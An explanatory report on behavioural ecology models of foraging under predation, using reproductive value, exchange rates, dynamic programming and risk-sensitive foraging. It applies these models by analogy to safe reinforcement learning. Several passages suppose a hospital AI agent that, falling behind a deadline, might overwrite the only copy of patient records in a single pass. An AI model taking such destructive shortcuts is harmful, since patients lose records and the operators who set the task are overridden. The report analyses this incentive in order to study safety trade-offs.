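# Trading safety against reward as an agent's state changes: what foraging under predation teaches

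## What do a foraging animal and an artificial agent have in common?

An animal forages under predation when feeding exposes it to predators, so eating more raises its chance of being killed. Behavioural ecologists, who explain behaviour by its effects on survival and reproduction, have modelled such problems mathematically since the 1970s. Designers of artificial agents face a similar problem whenever the quickest way to finish a task can also cause damage.

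The standard case in biology is a small bird in winter. A blue tit weighs 10 to 13 grams, keeps its body at 41 to 43 °C by day and may live in air 70 to 80 °C colder than its body. It cannot feed in the dark, so each day it must put on enough fat before dusk to burn overnight, and it starves before morning if it stores too little. Brodin, Nilsson and Nord (2017), in *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter*, put this daily requirement at almost 10% of the bird's lean mass.

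Small birds could carry much larger fat reserves than they do, but fat slows their take-off, making them easier for a sparrowhawk to catch, and putting it on means spending longer in the open. Brodin (2025), in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, describes an unplanned experiment in Wytham Woods near Oxford, where ornithologists have weighed great tits since 1947. Pesticides removed the sparrowhawks in the late 1950s, and the tits gained 0.9 g on average, around 5% of their lean mass. When the hawks returned in the 1970s, the tits lost the 0.9 g. Ornithologists had caught many of the birds repeatedly and saw that individuals had changed weight, which rules out natural selection as the explanation. Tits in parts of Britain that had kept their hawks showed no such change.

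Choosing where to feed raises the same conflict. On the Tyninghame estuary in Scotland, redshanks (a wading bird) feed either on a mudflat or on a saltmarsh. *Multiple effects of weather on the starvation and predation risk trade-off* (2003) reports that redshanks on the saltmarsh gained energy 23% faster and needed 40% less of it to keep warm, but their risk from sparrowhawks was 21 times higher. More redshanks used the saltmarsh when the weather made starvation on the mudflat more likely. Energy budgets alone accounted for 22% of the variation in where the birds fed. In *How starvation risk in Redshanks results in predation mortality from Sparrowhawks*, Cresswell and Whitfield conclude that as the birds compensate for the risk of starving, their risk from hawks rises, so a cold spell can lead to a redshank being killed by a hawk even if it never runs out of fat.

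Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to move its appointment records to a new system before the clinics open at eight, and gives it a fixed allowance of computing time. The agent can copy the records in small batches and check each one. Or it can overwrite the old files in a single pass, which is much faster but may destroy records that patients depend on. At two in the morning, with most of the allowance left, the agent can easily check every batch. At seven, with half the records still to move, only the single pass would finish in time. Like the redshank, the agent has a safe option that may be too slow and a fast one that is dangerous, and its incentive to choose the fast one depends on its progress so far.

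### State, value and policy

A *drive* is a tendency to pursue one kind of outcome, such as getting food, avoiding harm or finishing a task, whether or not feelings are involved. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, take the example of a vole that stays near cover while a hawk is overhead. Saying that the vole is afraid explains this behaviour by its mechanism. Their own models explain it by its payoff, since voles that avoid hawks survive and reproduce better. This kind of explanation works whatever the vole feels.

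*State* means the variables that describe an agent's present condition. For the bird, the most important is its energy *reserves*, the fat it carries. McNamara and colleagues let the state include anything of biological importance, including body temperature, the condition of the immune system, and things outside the body such as the number of young or the size of a territory. Social rank can matter too. Brodin reports that in willow tit flocks, dominant birds get to food first and carry about half a gram less fat than their subordinates. When researchers removed the dominant birds, the subordinates' fat fell to the level the dominants had carried. Reliable access to food partly substitutes for fat. For the hospital's agent, the state would include the computing time left, the records already moved, the time remaining and perhaps whether a backup exists.

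The value of a state to an animal is its *reproductive value*, the future reproduction the animal can expect from that state. McNamara and colleagues write this as V(x, t), the expected number of surviving offspring the animal will produce from time t onwards if its reserves at that time are x. When t is fixed, this can be shortened to V(x). A dead animal has a reproductive value of zero. In models that cover only a winter, V is often the probability of surviving it.

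In *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*, Houston, Fromhage and McNamara (2024) use reproductive value as a common currency to compare effects on energy, injury, mortality and reproduction. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* explains that such a currency must include magnitudes, not just a ranking of the options. For the redshanks, the saltmarsh ranks above the mudflat for food and below it for safety, but those rankings do not settle whether 23% more food is worth 21 times the danger.

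The mathematical frame that holds these pieces together is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods by which artificial agents learn from reward, uses the same frame, and Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019), in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, use a foraging bird to introduce it to both fields. An MDP divides time into steps and has four parts:

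- **States**: the possible conditions of the system, such as each level of fat the bird might have.
- **Actions**: what the agent can do in a state, such as feeding at one site or another.
- **A transition function**: the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- **A reward function**: the immediate *reward* for taking an action in a state. For the bird this can be survival; for an artificial agent it is whatever score the designer chose.

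A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy maximises the total reward the agent can expect over time. *Cost* measures the harm an action does or the resources it uses. Frankenhuis and colleagues note that the reward can include costs, so that a single number covers both. A designer can instead count cost separately and set a limit on it, and much of the work on safe reinforcement learning is about which of these approaches to use.

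A small case with invented numbers shows how to find an optimal policy. A bird needs two units of fat at dusk and has two rounds of feeding left. A sheltered site has no hawks and yields one unit half the time, otherwise nothing. An exposed site always yields one unit to a bird that survives the visit, but on one visit in ten a hawk kills the bird. Count survival overnight as 1 and death as 0, and start from the last round:

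- With two units already, the bird stays in shelter and V = 1.
- With one unit, shelter gives a 0.5 chance of survival and the exposed site gives 0.9. The bird should go out, and V = 0.9.
- With no fat, nothing it does will get it to two units, so V = 0.

Those values then serve as the payoffs for the round before. For a bird with one unit of fat, shelter is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, against 0.9 for the exposed site, so it should stay in shelter. For a bird with no fat, shelter is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the exposed site 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it should go out. The best choice for a bird with one unit is therefore shelter when two rounds remain and the exposed site when one remains. The bird's goal and the hawks are the same in both rounds, but with two rounds remaining it has more time to recover if it finds no food.

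Ecologists call this procedure dynamic programming, and they use it on much larger problems. Brodin and colleagues modelled a hundred-day winter in five-minute steps. Their bird could feed intensively, feed cautiously (for three-quarters of the energy at half the danger), rest, or alter its body temperature to save fuel. The optimal bird feeds intensively through the morning. After noon, as its target for dusk comes within reach, it mixes in some cautious feeding, the amount depending on its luck that afternoon. Doubling the food supply lets it rest until about eleven. The effect of the time remaining depends on the bird's reserves. Time pressure made the bird in the small example bolder, but these birds grow more careful as dusk approaches because most of them are on course to reach their target.

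*General Results concerning the Trade-Off between Gaining Energy and Avoiding Predation* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of foraging problem. In one, the animal must survive to a fixed time, and its success depends on its state at that time. In the other, it must reach a fixed state, such as breeding size, and its success depends on when it gets there. Artificial agents can also be given both kinds of task, such as "do as much as you can by eight" and "finish this as soon as you can".

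Artificial agents seldom get their policies by working backwards, because that calculation needs every probability in advance and a manageable number of states. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, in the world or in a simulation, and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward. Frankenhuis and colleagues recommend this method to ecologists for problems too large to solve exactly, though the resulting policy is only approximately optimal. Unlike backward calculation, learning about danger by trial also requires the agent to encounter some of it, unless a simulation can replace the real world.

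According to McNamara and colleagues, natural selection typically leaves real animals with simple rules of thumb rather than the optimal policy. These rules work well in the environment where they evolved but can misfire elsewhere. For example, many birds prefer to incubate the largest egg, and in artificial conditions some try to incubate objects too large to be eggs. An optimality model describes what selection favours, and an animal's actual rule may depart from it. Similarly, a trained agent's actual behaviour may depart from what its training reward favoured.

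Ecology and reinforcement learning define the environment differently, which causes trouble for anyone who reads both literatures. Ecologists treat the organism as the agent and its reserves as part of its own state, separate from the state of the environment. In reinforcement learning, as Frankenhuis and colleagues point out, the "environment" includes the organism's internal condition, so a robot's battery level is part of its environment. The mathematics is the same either way, provided the designer includes the battery level in what the agent observes, because a policy cannot respond to a variable the agent doesn't observe.

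### Danger and variance

In ordinary English, risk is the chance that something bad will happen. Economists and decision theorists mostly use the word for the spread of possible outcomes, good ones included. Behavioural ecologists use both senses. "Predation risk" is the chance that a predator kills the animal, while "risk-sensitive foraging" concerns how an animal responds to variable food. This report calls the first sense *danger*, meaning the chance that an action causes death or harm, and the second *variance*, meaning how widely the gain from an option is spread around its mean.

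McNamara and colleagues list the two choices as separate questions for a foraging bird. Should it use a reliable but mediocre food source or a highly variable one? And should it use a rich source with many predators or a poorer one with fewer? Both answers depend on the bird's reserves and on what it needs the food for, which is probably one reason people confuse the two questions.

They can point in opposite directions. Imagine two feeders, neither of which any hawk can reach. One gives four seeds an hour without fail. The other gives eight or none, with equal probability, so the mean is the same and only the variance differs. A bird that needs three more seeds in the last hour of daylight is certain to survive at the steady feeder and has an even chance at the variable one. If it needs six, the steady feeder guarantees that it starves and the variable feeder saves it half the time. An economist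 would call the bird that picks the variable feeder risk-seeking, yet it has chosen the option with the lowest chance of death. (Behavioural ecologists have turned this reversal into a general prediction, the energy budget rule.)

The hospital's agent could face either choice. Using an unfamiliar copying tool adds variance because the tool might take ten minutes or three hours, and if it is slow the job will be late. Writing over the only copy of the records is dangerous. An agent that falls behind might do both, but evidence that failing agents gamble on uncertain methods would not by itself show that they accept more danger to other people.

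### How far the comparison goes

Prey can make themselves safer in other ways than staying away from food. *The Ecology of Fear*, by Brown, Laundre and Gurung, describes animals that give up some feeding to reduce the risk of predation, either by dividing their time between safe and dangerous places or by stopping to look around while they feed. A deer that is too apprehensive misses good feeding, but it is likely to be killed by a mountain lion if it is not apprehensive enough. An artificial agent can similarly reduce risk by making backups, running tests and asking for permission, all of which take time it could have spent on the task.

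| Foraging animal | Artificial agent |
|---|---|
| Energy reserves | Budget left, or progress made |
| Food | Task reward |
| Predation | Safety violation |
| Watching for predators | Checks before acting |
| Dusk | Deadline |
| Starvation | Task failure |
| Reproductive value | Expected future reward from the present state |

Some rows fit better than others. A bird's fat is both its fuel and its progress towards the reserve it needs by dusk. An agent's budget shrinks as it makes progress, so budget and progress have to be separate variables. Starvation is also final, whereas the hospital can usually run its agent again the next night after a failed task.

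The main difference is that an animal bears the loss when it takes a danger, whereas an artificial agent's unsafe act mostly harms others. If a sparrowhawk catches a redshank, the redshank loses all the offspring it would have gone on to produce, so its reproductive value already accounts for the danger. If the hospital's agent destroys the records, patients miss their treatment, but the agent's expected reward does not change unless a designer has written that loss into the reward or the cost. There are exceptions, such as a robot that drives itself down a staircase, but they are not the cases that worry people most.

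Starvation and predation both end in the bird's death, so a model can add the two chances of dying. But a late transfer of records and a patient's lost appointment affect different people, and the task doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Which lessons from foraging carry over to artificial agents therefore depends on who bears the loss.

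## How much danger is food worth?

Whether the saltmarsh at Tyninghame is worth 21 times the danger to a redshank depends on how dangerous the mudflat is and how much the extra energy improves the bird's prospects. If hawks kill one mudflat bird in a million each hour, the danger on the saltmarsh is still very small. If they kill one in a thousand, they would kill about 70% of the birds that spent eight hours a day on the saltmarsh for a week.

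In the 1980s the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, as well as Marc Mangel and Colin Clark, began to convert both food and danger into reproductive value. According to *Modelling and interpreting fish bioenergetics*, this common currency transformed behavioural ecology. In the article's simplified version, fitness is the resources an animal can put into reproduction, multiplied by its chance of surviving long enough to use them. A 1% rise in one factor roughly offsets a 1% fall in the other, so the animal should accept a 1% fall in its chance of survival for anything much above 1% more resources. The full theory uses V(x) because food rarely raises future reproduction in strict proportion.

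### The exchange rate

McNamara and colleagues start with a vole hiding in cover. It can stay there and burn some of its reserves, or come out for an item of food, in which case a predator kills it with probability z. The vole should come out if the food would raise its reproductive value by more than z times the value it would have after eating and returning to cover.

Suppose a vole's chance of surviving the winter is 0.40 with one unit of reserves, 0.60 with two, 0.70 with three and 0.75 with four. If staying in cover would leave it with one unit and coming out to feed would leave it with two, the food adds 0.20 to its chance of survival and death would take away 0.60. The vole should come out if z, its chance of being killed while feeding, is below 0.20/0.60, or one in three. If the same food, with the same predator nearby, would leave it with four units instead of three, the food adds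 only 0.05 and death would take away 0.75, so z has to be below one in fifteen.

An animal that feeds continuously faces the same choice at every moment. Write g for the rate at which it gains energy and μ for its death rate. Ludwig and Rowe (1990), in *Life-History Strategies for Energy Gain and Predator Avoidance under Time Constraints*, derive the rule by looking at a very short time, dt:

1. The animal dies with probability μ·dt. Otherwise it gains g·dt of energy.
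2. Its expected value afterwards is (1 − μ·dt) × V(x + g·dt).
3. Because dt is small, V(x + g·dt) is very nearly V(x) + V'(x)·g·dt. Here V'(x) is the slope of V, or how much reproductive value one more unit of reserves adds.
4. Multiplying out, and dropping the tiny term that contains dt twice, leaves V(x) + [V'(x)·g − μ·V(x)]·dt.

V also changes over time, but that change is the same whichever option the animal takes, so the best option has the largest **V'(x)·g − μ·V(x)**. The first term is the rate at which feeding adds reproductive value, and the second is the rate at which danger removes it.

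Now compare two feeding sites, one of which offers extra energy Δg at the price of extra danger Δμ. The animal should use the richer site only if Δg·V'(x) is greater than Δμ·V(x). Rearranged, the condition is

Δμ / Δg < V'(x) / V(x).

The right-hand side is the *exchange rate*, the most extra danger an animal should accept for one more unit of food. Economists would call it a marginal rate of substitution. If it is 2% per gram, an extra gram per hour is worth up to an extra 2% chance of death per hour.

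The exchange rate usually falls as reserves rise, for two reasons. Each further gram does less to prevent starvation, so V'(x) gets smaller. V(x) also gets larger, and an animal with more to lose should accept less danger. Ecologists call this prediction asset protection. The first reason can fail near a threshold, such as the fat a bird needs to last the night, where one more gram may be worth a great deal.

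Better prospects do not always make an animal more careful. If a mild spring doubles V at every level of reserves, the animal has twice as much to gain from food and twice as much to lose by dying, so the exchange rate does not change. If the spring instead adds the same amount to V at every level of reserves, V(x) rises but V'(x) does not change, so the animal should accept less danger for the same food.

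The danger term includes V(x) because death ends the animal's own future. For the hospital's AI agent, this term is zero unless the designer adds a penalty, and without one the rule reduces to choosing the fastest option. A fixed penalty would not grow as the agent's prospects improve, so the agent would still lack the second of the animal's two reasons for caution.

Reproductive value can also measure other losses. In *Foraging currencies, metabolism and behavioural routines*, Houston and McNamara use the same units for energy, predation and the damage that hard work may do to an animal's body.

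Because the rule compares *extra* danger with *extra* food, death counts are a poor guide to what drives behaviour. In the models that McNamara and colleagues review, starvation tends to kill far fewer small birds in winter than predators do, even though the birds expose themselves to predators to avoid starving. The models also predict, surprisingly, that improving a food source can increase starvation. If a population divides its time between a poor, safe source and a rich, dangerous one, and the poor source becomes slightly better, the animals spend more time there and predators kill fewer of them. But more of them starve, because the safe source still provides less food than the dangerous one and their average intake drops.

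### Growing to a fixed size

Ecologists need V(x) to use the exchange rate and seldom know it, but in one case they can do without it. Suppose a young fish must grow to a certain size before it breeds, and loses nothing by getting there late as long as it survives. At growth rate g it takes 1/g days to gain one gram, and it faces a danger of μ on each of those days, so each gram exposes it to a danger of μ/g. The fish must gain the same number of grams wherever it feeds, so it has the best chance of surviving if it *minimises μ/g*, the danger per gram.

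The general rule gives the same answer. If delay carries no penalty, the fish's value V(x) does not change with time, so V'(x)·g − μ·V(x) must be zero at the best site and no higher anywhere else. The exchange rate V'(x)/V(x) then equals the lowest available μ/g, which is the most risk of death the fish should accept per gram gained.

Here is an example for a fish that needs to gain 10 grams, with invented figures:

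| | Weed bed | Open water |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per day | 0.1 g | 0.5 g |
| Death rate per day | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Days needed | 100 | 20 |
| Danger per gram (μ/g) | 2% | 1.2% |
| Chance of reaching full size | 82% | 89% |

Open water is the safer place for the fish to grow up, even though a day there is three times as dangerous as a day in the weeds, because the fish reaches full size in much less time. If more predators arrive and double the death rate in open water, each gram gained there carries a 2.4% risk of death, the chance of reaching full size drops to 79%, and the fish should stay in the weeds.

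That conclusion depends on delay having no penalty of its own. Suppose each day's delay reduces the value of reaching full size by 0.5%, perhaps because late breeders raise fewer young. Delay then works like an additional death rate, and the fish should minimise (μ + 0.5%)/g. Even with the extra predators, this is now 3.4% per gram in open water and 7% in the weeds, so the fish should go back to open water.

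The ratio also gives the wrong answer when food is so scarce that the animal loses weight everywhere. *Dining in danger*, a 2024 model of fish ecosystems, scores each behaviour by energy gain divided by mortality, which is the same rule with the ratio inverted. When the gain is negative, dividing it by a higher death rate brings the score closer to zero, so the formula would rank the more dangerous of two places with equal energy losses higher. In that case, the model's fish instead minimise their energy losses and ignore predators until food returns.

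Gilliam and Fraser tested a version of the rule in 1987 with juvenile creek chub, a small North American stream fish. They built an experimental stream with a foodless refuge and two feeding areas that had worms in the sediment. Adult creek chub, which eat juveniles, served as the predators. Because a juvenile could spend its spare time safely in the refuge, the rule simplified to collecting the day's food wherever the risk of death per unit eaten was lowest. They called this "minimise μ/f", where μ is the death rate and f is the gross feeding rate. If one area is twice as dangerous as the other, a fish should switch to the more dangerous area once it yields more than twice as much food.

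Before the choice trials, Gilliam and Fraser measured how the death rate depended on the number of adults and how the feeding rate depended on the density of worms. From these measurements, they could predict how many worms it would take to draw the juveniles into the more dangerous area. The fish's choices agreed well with that prediction. This agreement is better evidence for the model than a finding that fish avoid predators, which almost any theory would predict, because the model could have got the switching point wrong.

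Gotceitas tested whether young bluegill sunfish choose the patch with the lower μ/f or the one where they can eat fastest. He offered bluegills 3.5 to 5 cm long two patches of artificial weed, each holding damselfly nymphs as food. The patches had 100, 250 or 500 stems per square metre, and he tested every pairing of densities. He had measured the feeding rate and the risk of death at each density in separate trials. With no predator present, the bluegills chose the patch where they could eat fastest. With a largemouth bass present, they switched to the patch with the lower μ/f. Fifteen minutes after exposure to a bass, their choices fell between what the two rules predict.

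The two results are consistent with a single rule. Without a bass, μ is close to zero in both patches, so the danger per unit of food can't separate them and only the feeding rate matters. The in-between behaviour would follow if the fish took a while to revise their estimate of the danger, though Gotceitas's trials did not measure what the fish expected. Three stem densities allow only three pairings, so the experiment is much better at testing which patch the fish preferred than exactly how much danger they would accept for more food.

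Prey can also accept a worse diet in exchange for safety. *The Many Faces of Fear* describes grasshoppers that avoid spiders by moving from nutritious grasses to less nutritious broad-leaved plants.

### Surviving until a fixed time

A fish with a deadline can't simply minimise μ/g. Ludwig and Rowe point out that the ratio leaves out the time remaining, which affects the value of growing fast. Their theory covers insects that must be ready for winter and tadpoles in ponds that dry up. In the example above, with the extra predators, the weed bed is less dangerous per gram gained. But if the fish has only 40 days, it would gain just 4 grams there. To gain all 10 grams, it must spend at least 15 of those days in open water.

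If the danger at each site is the same for fish of all sizes, it doesn't matter when the fish spends its 15 days in open water, because the total danger is the same early or late. But predators usually find larger prey harder to catch. Ludwig and Rowe show that a small fish should then start in the weeds and move into open water later, when its size gives it some protection. They also work through the opposite case, in which the habitat with faster growth also has the lower μ/g. There, small fish start in the more dangerous habitat, and those that grow large move to the safer one because they now have more to lose than they could gain by growing further. An approaching deadline can therefore make an animal either bolder or more careful.

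Houston, McNamara and Hutchinson's *General Results concerning the Trade-Off between Gaining Energy and Avoiding Predation* provides a baseline result, the *Risk-spreading Theorem*. Under certain conditions, an animal that must survive to a fixed time does best to keep its behaviour constant. Roughly, food must arrive predictably, and neither the yield nor the danger of feeding can depend on the animal's reserves.

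Danger typically rises faster than intake, since an animal that feeds harder has less time to look up. Suppose a bird needs 16 units of food in eight hours. The danger each hour is 1 in 10,000 if it feeds at one unit an hour, 4 in 10,000 at two units and 9 in 10,000 at three. Feeding steadily at two units an hour adds up to 32 in 10,000 over the eight hours. Four hours at three units and four at one provide the same food but add up to 40 in 10,000. Slowing down from three units to two saves 5 in 10,000, while speeding up from one to two adds only 3, so the bird reduces its total danger by feeding at the same rate every hour.

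In terms of the exchange rate, V(x) rises through the day because the bird has already come through part of the day's danger. V'(x) rises in exactly the same proportion, because extra fat is more likely to be useful to a bird that is more likely to be alive at dusk. Their ratio therefore stays constant, at a level that depends on the reserves the bird will have at dusk. (In constrained reinforcement learning, the Lagrange multiplier is a price of a similar kind.)

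Low reserves alone therefore do not justify extra danger. A small bird is much leaner at nine in the morning than it will be at dusk, but if it is on schedule, it should take no more risk to feed than it will at three in the afternoon. Its behaviour should change when something alters the reserves it is likely to have at dusk.

Real conditions seldom meet the baseline, and Houston, McNamara and Hutchinson analyse what happens when they don't. These are the main complications, with the direction in which each one would usually push behaviour:

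- Food supply or energy use is random. A lucky bird gets ahead of schedule and can ease off, while an unlucky one has to feed harder.
- The food may run out early, for instance when snow covers it. The bird should then feed harder at the start.
- Danger depends on reserves. If fat makes a bird slower to take off, it should put off gaining weight until late in the day.
- Energy use depends on reserves. A heavy bird burns more fuel in flight, which is another reason to gain weight late.
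- The ability to get food depends on state. If larger animals catch more prey, growth brings further growth, and the animal should accept more danger early on.
- Being late carries a penalty. Each hour then has a cost of its own, so the animal should accept more danger to finish sooner.

Several of these can make an animal eat less as time goes on. *General Results* offers a variety of explanations in which eating less is the best policy, though an observer might attribute the decline to a full stomach.

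### Measuring the price of danger

Nobody can observe V(x) directly in a wild animal. The ecologist Joel Brown found in the 1980s that researchers could estimate how much food an animal needs to gain to accept danger from the food it leaves behind.

A rodent digging seeds out of a tray of sand finds them quickly at first and then more and more slowly. At some point it should stop. Brown's condition for stopping is that the harvest rate has fallen to the sum of three costs, all in units of food per hour:

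harvest rate = energy spent + cost of predation + value of missed opportunities.

The middle term, the *foraging cost of predation*, follows from the exchange rate. If danger reduces reproductive value by μ·V(x) an hour and a gram of food adds V'(x), the animal needs μ·V(x)/V'(x) grams an hour to break even. At a death rate of 0.1% an hour and an exchange rate of 2% per gram, that is 0.05 grams an hour. A better-fed animal, with an exchange rate of 0.5% per gram, would need 0.2 grams an hour to make up for the same danger.

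The review *Hazardous duty pay and the foraging cost of predation* (2004) concludes that the foraging cost of predation can be the largest of all a forager's costs. It also reports that, as the formula predicts, this cost rises as the risk of death increases, as the forager's energy state improves, and as extra energy becomes less valuable. It adds that animals' feeding choices often reflect predation risk more accurately than counts of the prey that predators kill. Those counts can mislead because frightened animals avoid the most dangerous places, so few of them die there.

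The *giving-up density* is the amount of food left when an animal stops foraging in a patch. To compare the danger of two places, researchers can mix the same amount of seed into two trays of the same sand, put one under a bush and the other in the open, and weigh the seed left in the morning. The energy spent on digging and the value of doing something else should be about the same for both trays. So if the animals left more seed in the open, they treated the open as more dangerous.

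The amount of food an animal leaves in a patch, its giving-up density, depends on how well fed the animal is as well as on danger. Kotler (1997), in *Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment*, varied both food and owls to compare four models of how gerbils use patches of food. The gerbils left more seed when owls were present, and also when he gave them extra food. Brown's model fitted best, and it predicts both effects, since a well-fed gerbil has more to lose and less need of another seed.

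An animal can respond to danger by leaving a patch sooner or by looking up more often, which slows its feeding. *Vigilance, patch use and habitat selection* (Brown, 1999) shows how to tell these responses apart. An animal that harvests more slowly at a given density of food is spending more time on watch, while one that leaves when its harvest rate is still high is cutting its visit short. The model predicts that when vigilance works better, the animal will look up more but leave less food, because it can feed for longer at an acceptable level of danger.

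Another method is to add food to the dangerous place until animals use it as much as the safe one. Abrahams did this with small tropical fish in *Behavioural decisions of guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, and he and Lawrence Dill published the work in 1989. He started from the ideal free distribution, which predicts that animals able to move freely will spread out until none could do better by moving. If ten guppies share two feeders that each deliver 100 items of food, and there is no predator, five fish should use each feeder and get 20 items apiece. If a predator near one feeder leaves four fish there and six at the other, the four get 25 items each and the six get about 17. The difference of about eight items is the extra food a guppy needs to accept the danger.

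Abrahams then added food to the dangerous feeder to see whether the fish would come back. The added food fully offset the danger for females but not for males. One possible reason is that female guppies keep growing as adults and larger females have more young, so extra food remains valuable to them, while for males each additional item may be worth less than the last. If so, an estimate based on small differences in food would be too low for the amount needed to offset the danger for males.

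Moody, Houston and McNamara used models of how animals divide between feeding sites to criticise attempts to express danger as a fixed quantity of food. They found that the effect of adding food at both sites depends on how long the increase will last. If today's extra food leaves an animal's future expectations unchanged, it promotes use of the dangerous site. The extra food has the opposite effect if the animal can expect the better conditions to continue indefinitely, because the animal then has more to lose by dying and any one meal matters less. Group size also affects how much food is worth the danger, since each animal in a larger group may be less likely to be the one killed. When both sites are dangerous, this can produce more than one stable way for the group to divide.

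Some of the clearest measurements of how much food offsets danger come from Allenby's gerbil, a desert rodent that weighs about 25 grams. In *The costs of apprehensive foraging*, Abramsky, Rosenzweig and Subach (2002) divided two-hectare field enclosures into halves and made one half dangerous, either by having trained owls fly over it or by simulating the light of a full moon. The gerbils moved their feeding to the other half. The researchers then scattered increasing amounts of seed in the dangerous half, and the gerbils gradually moved back. Activity in the two halves evened out at between 4.24 and 5.64 grams of added seed per gerbil per hectare each night with owls, and between 4.24 and 8.47 grams with moonlight. At a rough guess, then, offsetting the owls took about a fifth of a gerbil's body weight in seed every night, though the gerbils may have eaten less than they were offered. Abramsky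 and colleagues also estimated that gerbils under threat spent at least a quarter of their foraging time on watch.

A later study of the same species, *How do Allenby's gerbils titrate risk and reward* (2020), compared owls with vipers. Owls made the open ground dangerous, and patches there had to be four times as rich as patches under bushes before gerbils valued them equally. Vipers made the bushes dangerous, so bush patches had to be two to four times as rich as open ones. With both predators present, open patches had to be four times as rich, as with owls alone. The study concludes that the combined risk equaled that of the more dangerous predator. The method can't fully establish this, because it compares two places and would miss any danger that increased equally in both.

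Extra food does not always bring animals into a dangerous place. In *Axes of fear for stream fish*, researchers delivered food to juvenile steelhead trout in enclosures in a natural stream, at spots that differed in depth and distance from cover, and recorded the harvest rate at which the fish gave up each spot. The fish stayed out of very shallow water at every food delivery rate tested. A higher rate might have drawn them in, or they may avoid such water however much food it holds, and the experiment does not show which is true.

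## When does falling behind make risk the best choice?

We can use the exchange rate to calculate how much danger one more gram of food is worth only if we already know V(x). When a forager has a deadline, V depends on its reserves, the time left, and what it will do later. For example, food eaten at noon is worth little to a bird that will find plenty at three. *Dynamic state-variable models* account for this with dynamic programming, the backward calculation that gave the best policy for the bird with two rounds of feeding.

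### Working backwards from dusk

McNamara and colleagues model a bird that feeds by day and rests at night. They first assign a value to each level of reserves at dusk. In the simplest version, reserves that will not last the night are worth nothing, and all larger reserves are worth the same amount. A bird one gram short of this *threshold* is therefore as badly off as a bird ten grams short. They then work backward step by step to dawn. The value of having reserves x at time t, V(x, t), is the largest average of V(x′, t + 1) that any action can achieve, where x′ is the bird's reserves after the action and death counts as zero.

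Suppose a forager has four rounds of feeding before dark and needs n units of food to survive the night. The safe site gives 1 unit a round. The dangerous site gives 2 units, but each visit carries a 10% chance of death. A forager that survives a visit always gets the full amount of food, so the only uncertainty is whether it survives the visit.

With one round left, a forager that needs 1 unit stays safe and is certain to survive. If it needs 2 it must go to the dangerous site, and V = 0.9. If it needs 3 it will starve whatever it does. Now take a forager that needs 4 units with two rounds left. A safe visit would leave it needing 3 with one round to go, which is worth nothing. A dangerous visit would leave it needing 2, which is worth 0.9 if it lives, so V = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Carrying on in this way gives the chance of survival under the best policy:

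| Units still needed | 1 round left | 2 rounds left | 3 rounds left | 4 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.656 |
| 9 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start of the day, survival is certain for n up to 4. Each further unit requires replacing a safe visit with a dangerous one, which multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9. At n = 8, all four visits are dangerous.

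In the row for 4 units, a forager with four rounds can stay safe all day. If it loses the first round to a storm, it has to make one dangerous visit, and if it loses two rounds, both remaining visits must be dangerous. After three lost rounds it cannot survive at all. Being behind justifies only as much danger as it takes to catch up. A forager that is one unit short should make only one dangerous visit, because a second would add another 10% chance of death and bring it food it doesn't need.

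If the forager needs more than 8 units, every policy ends in death, so danger no longer affects its choice. The model gives both sites a value of zero and favours neither, so any other consideration, however small, can decide the choice. Suppose one night in twenty is so mild that even a hungry forager survives. A forager that needs 9 units should then stay at the safe site all day, because each visit to the dangerous site would reduce its small chance of survival by a tenth.

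If failure is milder still, even a forager that could reach its target should sometimes give up. Suppose a forager needs 8 units but has a 70% chance of surviving the night if it goes hungry. Staying safe is then better than making four dangerous visits, which give it a 65.6% chance. How much danger a failing forager should accept therefore depends on how bad failure is, which the modeller decides when setting the values at dusk.

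When n is 5 and the amount of food at each site is certain, it makes no difference which of the four visits is the dangerous one. If the safe site yields 2 units instead of 1 on a quarter of visits, the forager should leave the dangerous visit until last, because it may get enough food without it. Waiting raises its chance of survival from 90% to about 96%. If the dangerous site is sometimes empty, it is better to go there early, while there is still time for another try.

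### Gambling on variable food

Without predators, as at the two feeders no hawk could reach, only variance matters. A forager with one choice left, between a sure 3 units of food and an even chance of 0 or 6, should take the sure option if it needs 2 units and the gamble if it needs 4.

The *energy budget rule* generalises this case. A forager choosing between options with the same mean intake should take the less variable one if its expected intake covers its needs, and the more variable one if it doesn't. Thomas Caraco and colleagues brought the idea into foraging research in 1980, and David Stephens derived the rule mathematically in 1981.

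Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, go through Stephens's derivation. Let R be the reserves a bird needs at dusk. Assume that the reserves it will actually have follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The bird's *z-score* is

z = (R − m) / σ,

and its chance of surviving the night is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The bird should therefore choose the option with the lowest z. If it expects more than it needs, z is negative, and a smaller σ pushes it further below zero. If it expects less than it needs, z is positive, and a larger σ brings it closer to zero. For a bird that needs 10 units, the chances of survival are:

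| Expected reserves | Steady food (σ = 1) | Variable food (σ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98% | 69% |
| 8 | 2% | 31% |

The z-score can also be used to compare options with different means. If the variable food in the top row gave 14 units on average, the bird's chance would rise only to 84%, so it should still take the steady food and accept a lower average. McNamara and Houston (1992), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*, describe this trade-off in a model of prey choice. Near dusk, a bird with good reserves should eat every item it meets, including poor ones that reduce its average intake, because this makes its intake steadier. A bird in danger of falling short should eat only the more profitable prey, which raises both the mean and the variance of its intake.

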